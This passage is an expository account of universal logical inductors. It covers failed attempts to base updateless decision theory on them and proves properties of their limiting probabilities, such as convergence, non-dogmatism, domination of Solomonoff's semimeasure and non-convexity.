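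The attempt fails because P_n can predict digits of π without any axioms or theorems of arithmetic. Suppose the bits of the string begin like π in binary. A short program can compute π, so a trader can bet that the string will continue to match it. A string that matches π for a very long time and then departs needs a longer description and gets little probability. If P_n comes from a late enough day, the agent therefore gives almost no weight to worlds where the digit is different. Garrabrant concludes that universal induction is "not a model for uncertainty about the output of computations". It models uncertainty about which theory is true, which he considers mostly a distraction from the real problem.

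By May 2017, Garrabrant had written in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that universal inductors "do not work for this purpose". The other obstacle in that post is that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and one trader holds most of the market's money. This trader bets that if the agent takes the $10, it will end up with less than $5. The agent believes the market and takes the $5. The bet is then canceled, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

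A commenter on the post replied that this example can be solved if the inductor's prices are consistent and theorems have probability 1. A universal inductor conditioned on theorems meets both requirements. Once the agent's theory proves "if I take the $10, I get $10", no world remains in which that trader could be right. This doesn't help when the agent can't prove such statements in time, which is when Garrabrant wanted it to use inductive reasoning.

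Another remedy is for the agent to try each action at random now and then. This works for the choice between $5 and $10, but it fails if a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent pays it a large bonus when the predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor can't foresee the random trials, so they don't affect the bonus. Each trial makes the $10 look better, so the agent ends up taking the $10 and losing the bonus.

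In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen, one of Garrabrant's co-authors on logical induction, tries to teach a universal inductor what would happen under each action. Traders receive a possible action as an extra input and place separate orders for each one. Each action has its own distribution over bit strings, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Later calculations of the traders' budgets count only the orders for the action the agent took. The distributions for the actions taken form a universal inductor, even against traders who know what the agent did. But the predictions for all other actions go untested, and Benson-Tilsen thinks the scheme probably suffers from false beliefs about them.

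### Demski's alternatives

Demski responded to Garrabrant's obstacles in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (May 2017). His approach assumes that the agent already has correct beliefs about what other strategies would have earned. The agent then considers a sequence of similar problems, such as one for each digit of π, and follows the strategy with the best average. Always paying the $100 has the best average because it earns $10,000 on about half the digits. But the answer depends on the sequence, since paying never earns anything if the sequence contains only the even digits. Demski compares choosing a sequence to choosing a prior and suggests, as a rule of thumb, picking the broader sequence unless there is a reason not to.

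Garrabrant's failed attempt removed the theorems but kept all the computing time, which is enough to find a digit of π. In Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, from December 2017, the agent instead runs a logical inductor up to some early day f(n) and uses that day's prices to choose a policy for how to use the prices from day n. If the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n), the agent choosing the policy still assigns a probability of about 50% to the digit being even, so it commits to paying. This works with any logical inductor and doesn't require a universal one.

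The drawback is that f is hard to choose. If f(n) is too late, the agent already knows the digit, and if it is too early, the prices are still poor and the agent may choose a bad policy. Demski called the method "just a dirty trick" and found no principled way to set f.

Demski was also fairly sure that the method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its random trials. In Demski's sketch of the argument, the agent eventually finds a proof that crossing is bad and from then on crosses only in those trials, and a slower f only delays this.

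In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions of updateless decision theory and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

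## What is known about the limiting probabilities

Conditioning works because a universal inductor's probabilities converge and the limit is positive for every consistent theory. Both facts follow from arguments about simple traders.

### Why the prices converge

Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that every price converges. If the price of b1 never settled, it would keep crossing some gap, for example by dropping below 40 cents and rising above 50 cents infinitely often. A trader could then exploit the market by buying a share below 40 cents, selling it above 50 cents, and waiting for the next drop. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk. Their proof uses a smoothed version of these trades to satisfy the continuity rule.

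"Logical Induction" needs further traders to show that the limiting probabilities of its inductors are consistent with each other. This is simpler to show for a universal inductor, because equations such as P_n(1) = P_n(10) + P_n(11) hold every day and so also hold in the limit. P_∞ is therefore a probability distribution on infinite bit strings.

### Why no prefix ends at 0

Every prefix, such as 101, has a limiting probability above 0. A trader with $1 can buy one share in the prefix when its price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than $1 in total. If the price tended to 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares, each worth $1 if the string begins with 101. The empty deductive process never rules that out, so the trader would exploit the market. The same argument applies to any sentence that is true for some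 bit strings. Applying it to a sentence's negation shows that any sentence false for some bit strings has a limiting probability below 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show that simple sentences can't end up too close to 0. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. For each inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that every φ that is true in some string satisfies

P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^−κ(φ).

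Under fair coin flips, a prefix of a million 0s has probability 2^−1,000,000. P_∞ gives this prefix a far higher probability because a short program can print the sentence describing it.

The proof uses a family of traders. Trader k buys up to k+1 shares of each sentence φ whose price is below 2^−κ(φ)/(k+1), so it spends at most 2^−κ(φ) dollars on each sentence and at most $1 in total. No program can compute κ exactly, but the trader can use the shortest program it has found so far. If no constant C worked, each trader k would find some sentence cheap enough to buy all k+1 shares, for a possible profit of at least k dollars.

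A combination of these traders makes unlimited profits, even if none of them does on its own. The combination uses traders 2, 8, 24, 64 and so on, with their trades scaled by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Together they can lose at most $1, while their separate possible profits are at least $1, $2, $3, $4 and so on. The combined trader would exploit the market, so some constant C must work.

### Theories with infinitely many axioms

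Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, so the whole theory can have probability 0 even if each axiom has a positive probability. For example, if each axiom independently had a probability of 50%, the probability that the first 20 were all true would be below one in a million, and the probability of the whole theory would be 0.

Let ψ_n now be the conjunction of the first n axioms. This time, trader k buys shares of any ψ_n priced below 1/(k+1), up to k+1 shares in total, so it spends at most $1. If the limiting probabilities of the ψ_n tended to 0, every trader would eventually buy all its shares. Since the axioms are consistent, they are all true in some bit string, where trader k's shares are worth k+1 dollars. Combining the traders as before would then exploit the market, so the limiting probabilities of all the ψ_n must stay above a single ε > 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this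 uniform non-dogmatism, and it holds for any consistent list of sentences that a program can produce.

The binary digits of π provide such a list: "bit 1 is a 1, bit 2 is a 1, bit 3 is a 0", and so on. P_∞ therefore gives this infinite string a probability p above 0. The probabilities of its prefixes fall towards p, so the ratio of each one to the one before tends to 1. Given enough correct digits, P_∞ therefore assigns the next correct digit a probability close to 1, which is why Garrabrant's updateless agent could not stay uncertain about π.

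It also follows that no program can compute P_∞. With such a program, one could build a string by always adding the less likely next bit. The probability of its prefixes would fall by about half or more with each bit and so tend to 0. But the string would be computable, so its probability would have to be positive.

P_∞ is limit-computable but not computable. For each prefix σ, a program can compute the prices P_1(σ), P_2(σ) and so on, which converge to P_∞(σ). But no program can calculate, for every prefix and every margin of error, a step after which the prices stay within that margin of their limit. Such a program could be used to compute P_∞.

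Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel study a similar tension for probabilities on sentences of arithmetic in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026). If every true sentence must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, because arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The most natural weaker requirement, which uses provability instead of truth, allows definable probabilities, but they still aren't computable. The limit of a universal inductor conditioned on Peano arithmetic is also definable but not computable.

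Even someone who had P_∞ could not use it as the prices every day. *Logical Induction* doesn't discuss this case, but *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* describes a trader that exploits any fixed prices. Each day, the trader sells everything it holds and spends $1 on the next prefix in a list of all prefixes. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than that. There are 1,024 prefixes of length 10, so at least one costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar, and the trader can buy at least 1,024 shares of it. Its possible profits have no upper bound along the string that always takes the less likely next bit.

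According to the post, this suggests that the criterion is too strict. One suggested remedy is to count unlimited profits only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. Another is to require the trader's wealth to grow to infinity and stay high, since this trader is usually down $1 in the string where it occasionally does very well. A reply to the post sketches a trader that would defeat the second remedy. It spends 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, each time on a sentence whose price is at most that amount and which implies all the earlier ones. It keeps these shares, so if all the sentences are true, its wealth grows without limit.

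### Doing at least as well as Solomonoff's method

The mixture of programs in Solomonoff induction is called a universal semimeasure, M. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that the probabilities of 010 and 011 may add up to less than the probability of 01. The missing probability comes from programs that print 01 and then run forever without printing anything else.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why the theory accepts this defect. No program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else. But a program can list all semimeasures whose values can be approximated from below, meaning by computable lower bounds that rise towards the true value. A weighted mixture of everything on this list is also on the list, and it dominates every other member.

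P dominates Q if there is a constant ε > 0 such that P(σ) > ε × Q(σ) for every prefix σ. This limits how much better Q can predict a string than P, however long the string is. Suppose ε is 1/1,000, and on certain bits Q gives the correct value a probability of 90% while P gives it 50%. Each such bit multiplies the ratio Q(σ)/P(σ) by 1.8, and the ratio must stay below 1,000. If P and Q agree on all other bits, this can happen at most 11 times, because 1.8^12 is more than 1,000.

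Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_∞ dominates M. Trader k again has $1 to spend. It runs programs to find lower bounds on M and buys shares in a prefix when their price is less than 1/(2k+2) of the prefix's bound. Averaged over strings weighted by M, these shares therefore pay at least 2k+2 dollars per dollar spent. If P_∞ did not dominate M, the trader would eventually spend at least half its dollar, so its average payout would be at least k+1 dollars. Some string must pay at least the average, so trader k would have a possible profit of at least k dollars, and the traders could be combined as before.

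M does not dominate P_∞ in return. To show this, Garrabrant and colleagues consider the set of strings in which bit n equals the nth program's output whenever that output is 0 or 1. All other bits are free. A program can list these constraints by running every program and adding a constraint whenever one finishes, so by uniform non-dogmatism, P_∞ gives this set a positive probability.

If M also gave the set positive probability, a program could compute one of these strings by taking a weighted majority vote on each bit. But no program can. If one could, another program could calculate the bit at its own position in the list and output the opposite, which would violate the constraint. M therefore gives the set probability 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on logical induction, gives the completions of Peano arithmetic as another example.

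### Choosing a limit in advance

These lower bounds still allow many different limits. For any distribution on infinite bit strings, any finite set of prefixes and any margin of error, some universal inductor has a limit that matches the distribution on those prefixes to within that margin. In other words, the limits are dense under weak convergence.

The proof adds a trader named Vice to TradingFirm, the combined trader from the construction. Vice has a target probability for each of several sentences, exactly one of which must be true. It buys a sentence when the price is below the target and sells when the price is above, in an amount equal to the difference. Unlike the other traders, Vice has no budget limit.

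Suppose the target for b1 is 1/3, so the target for "not b1" is 2/3. If b1 costs 20 cents, Vice buys 0.133 shares of b1 and sells 0.133 shares of "not b1". If b1 is true, Vice gains 10.7 cents on each trade, or 21.3 cents in total. If b1 is false, Vice loses 2.7 cents on each, or 5.3 cents in total.

| Price of b1 | Vice's daily gain if b1 is true | Daily gain if b1 is false | Average, with a 1/3 chance of b1 |
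|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | +$0.213 | −$0.053 | +$0.036 |
| $0.30 | +$0.047 | −$0.020 | +$0.002 |
| $0.50 | −$0.167 | +$0.167 | +$0.056 |

The last column equals 2 × (target − price)², which is never negative, so Vice's average total, calculated with the target probabilities, can never fall.

MarketMaker, the price-setting routine, prevents TradingFirm from gaining more than $1 in any world. The other traders can lose at most $2 between them, so Vice can never be more than $3 ahead. This also limits Vice's losses. If Vice is at most $3 ahead when b1 is true, it can be at most $1.50 behind when b1 is false, since otherwise the weighted average would be negative. Similarly, Vice can be at most $6 behind when b1 is true.

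Because Vice's losses are bounded, no other trader can make unlimited profits at its expense. The market is therefore still a universal inductor, and its prices converge. The price of b1 can't converge to 20 cents, because Vice would then gain about 21 cents a day in worlds where b1 is true and eventually pass the $3 limit. Any other price below 1/3 leads to the same contradiction, and any price above 1/3 leads to it in worlds where b1 is false, so the price must converge to exactly 1/3.

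The targets must be fractions strictly between 0 and 1. A target of 0 for a sentence would remove the limit on Vice's losses in worlds where that sentence is true, and no universal inductor can give such a sentence a limiting probability of 0. Vice can still use a tiny target, such as one in a trillion, so the theorem guarantees only a close match.

The logical induction criterion therefore doesn't determine the limiting probability of an undecidable sentence. The same proof works for logical inductors over other theories. If ZFC is consistent, one logical inductor over it can converge to 1% for the continuum hypothesis and another to 99%, and no efficient trader can exploit either one. A particular probability, or even a reasonable one, has to come from how the inductor is built.

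### What no limit can do

The freedom to choose doesn't extend to infinite strings. No universal inductor's limit gives positive probability to a single string that is not limit-computable.

Suppose a limit gave a probability of 10% to a string that isn't limit-computable. The probabilities of the string's prefixes would fall towards 10%, so some prefix would have a probability below 20%. The string would account for more than half of that prefix's probability. One could then guess any later bit by comparing all the continuations of the prefix up to that bit and picking the one with the highest probability on day n. As n grows, these probabilities converge, so the guess eventually settles on the correct continuation. The string would be limit-computable after all.

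A distribution that puts all its probability on such a string can therefore be matched as closely as desired on any finite set of prefixes, but every universal inductor's limit gives the string itself probability 0.

There are also only countably many limits, because each universal inductor is a computable sequence and there are only countably many programs. Two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages, one for each weight between 0 and 1. Most of these averages therefore can't be limits, so the set of limits is not convex. This answers a question that Sam Eisenstat asked in a comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*. The reply suggests a more interesting question, which is whether averages with computable weights are always limits.

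*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows that the average of two logical inductors may not be a logical inductor. The result concerns their day-by-day prices. The paper starts with a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic and considers sentences φ_n that say "the price of φ_n on day n is below 50 cents". This inductor's prices for them tend to 50 cents. A second inductor also cannot be exploited by slower traders, which have enough time to calculate the first one's prices, so its own prices tend to $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones. The average of the two therefore tends to 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones. A trader can exploit this average by buying the true sentences and selling the false ones, gaining about 25 cents each time a sentence is proved or disproved.

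### Do the limits dominate each other?

Garrabrant ended his 2016 post by asking whether the limits P_∞ and P′_∞ of any two universal inductors must dominate each other. The question still seems to be open. It is equivalent to the same question about logical inductors over any one theory.

The open question is whether the ratio between the two limits can get arbitrarily close to 0 as prefixes get longer. A difference on a few prefixes doesn't answer it. For example, if one limit gives b1 a probability of 1/3 and the other gives it one in a million, an ε below three in a million still works for that prefix.

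Any two universal semimeasures dominate each other, because each dominates a class that includes the other. The same reasoning works for the reflective predictors that Kusum studies, as long as they use the same oracle. The reasoning fails for universal inductors because P_∞ can't be approximated from below, so it doesn't belong to the class that P′_∞ is known to dominate. A trader in the second market could compute P_n(σ) and buy σ whenever its price was too low compared with P_n(σ). But P_n(σ) may fall later, and then the trader has spent its money on a prefix that wasn't underpriced. The traders that enforce domination of M don't have this problem, because their lower bounds never fall.

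Every limit of an ordinary universal inductor is also the limit of one that withstands exponential-time traders. The stronger inductor keeps the ordinary one's probabilities from only some of its days, so both have the same limit. Giving traders more time therefore doesn't help to find a counterexample.

One way to answer no would be to find an infinite string that has positive probability in one limit and probability 0 in another. The string would have to be limit-computable but not computable, because every limit gives positive probability to computable strings and probability 0 to strings that aren't limit-computable. One string of this kind has 1 as its nth bit if the nth program ever halts, and 0 otherwise. A program can guess 0 for each bit and change the guess to 1 if the nth program halts, but no program can always tell whether a 0 is final.
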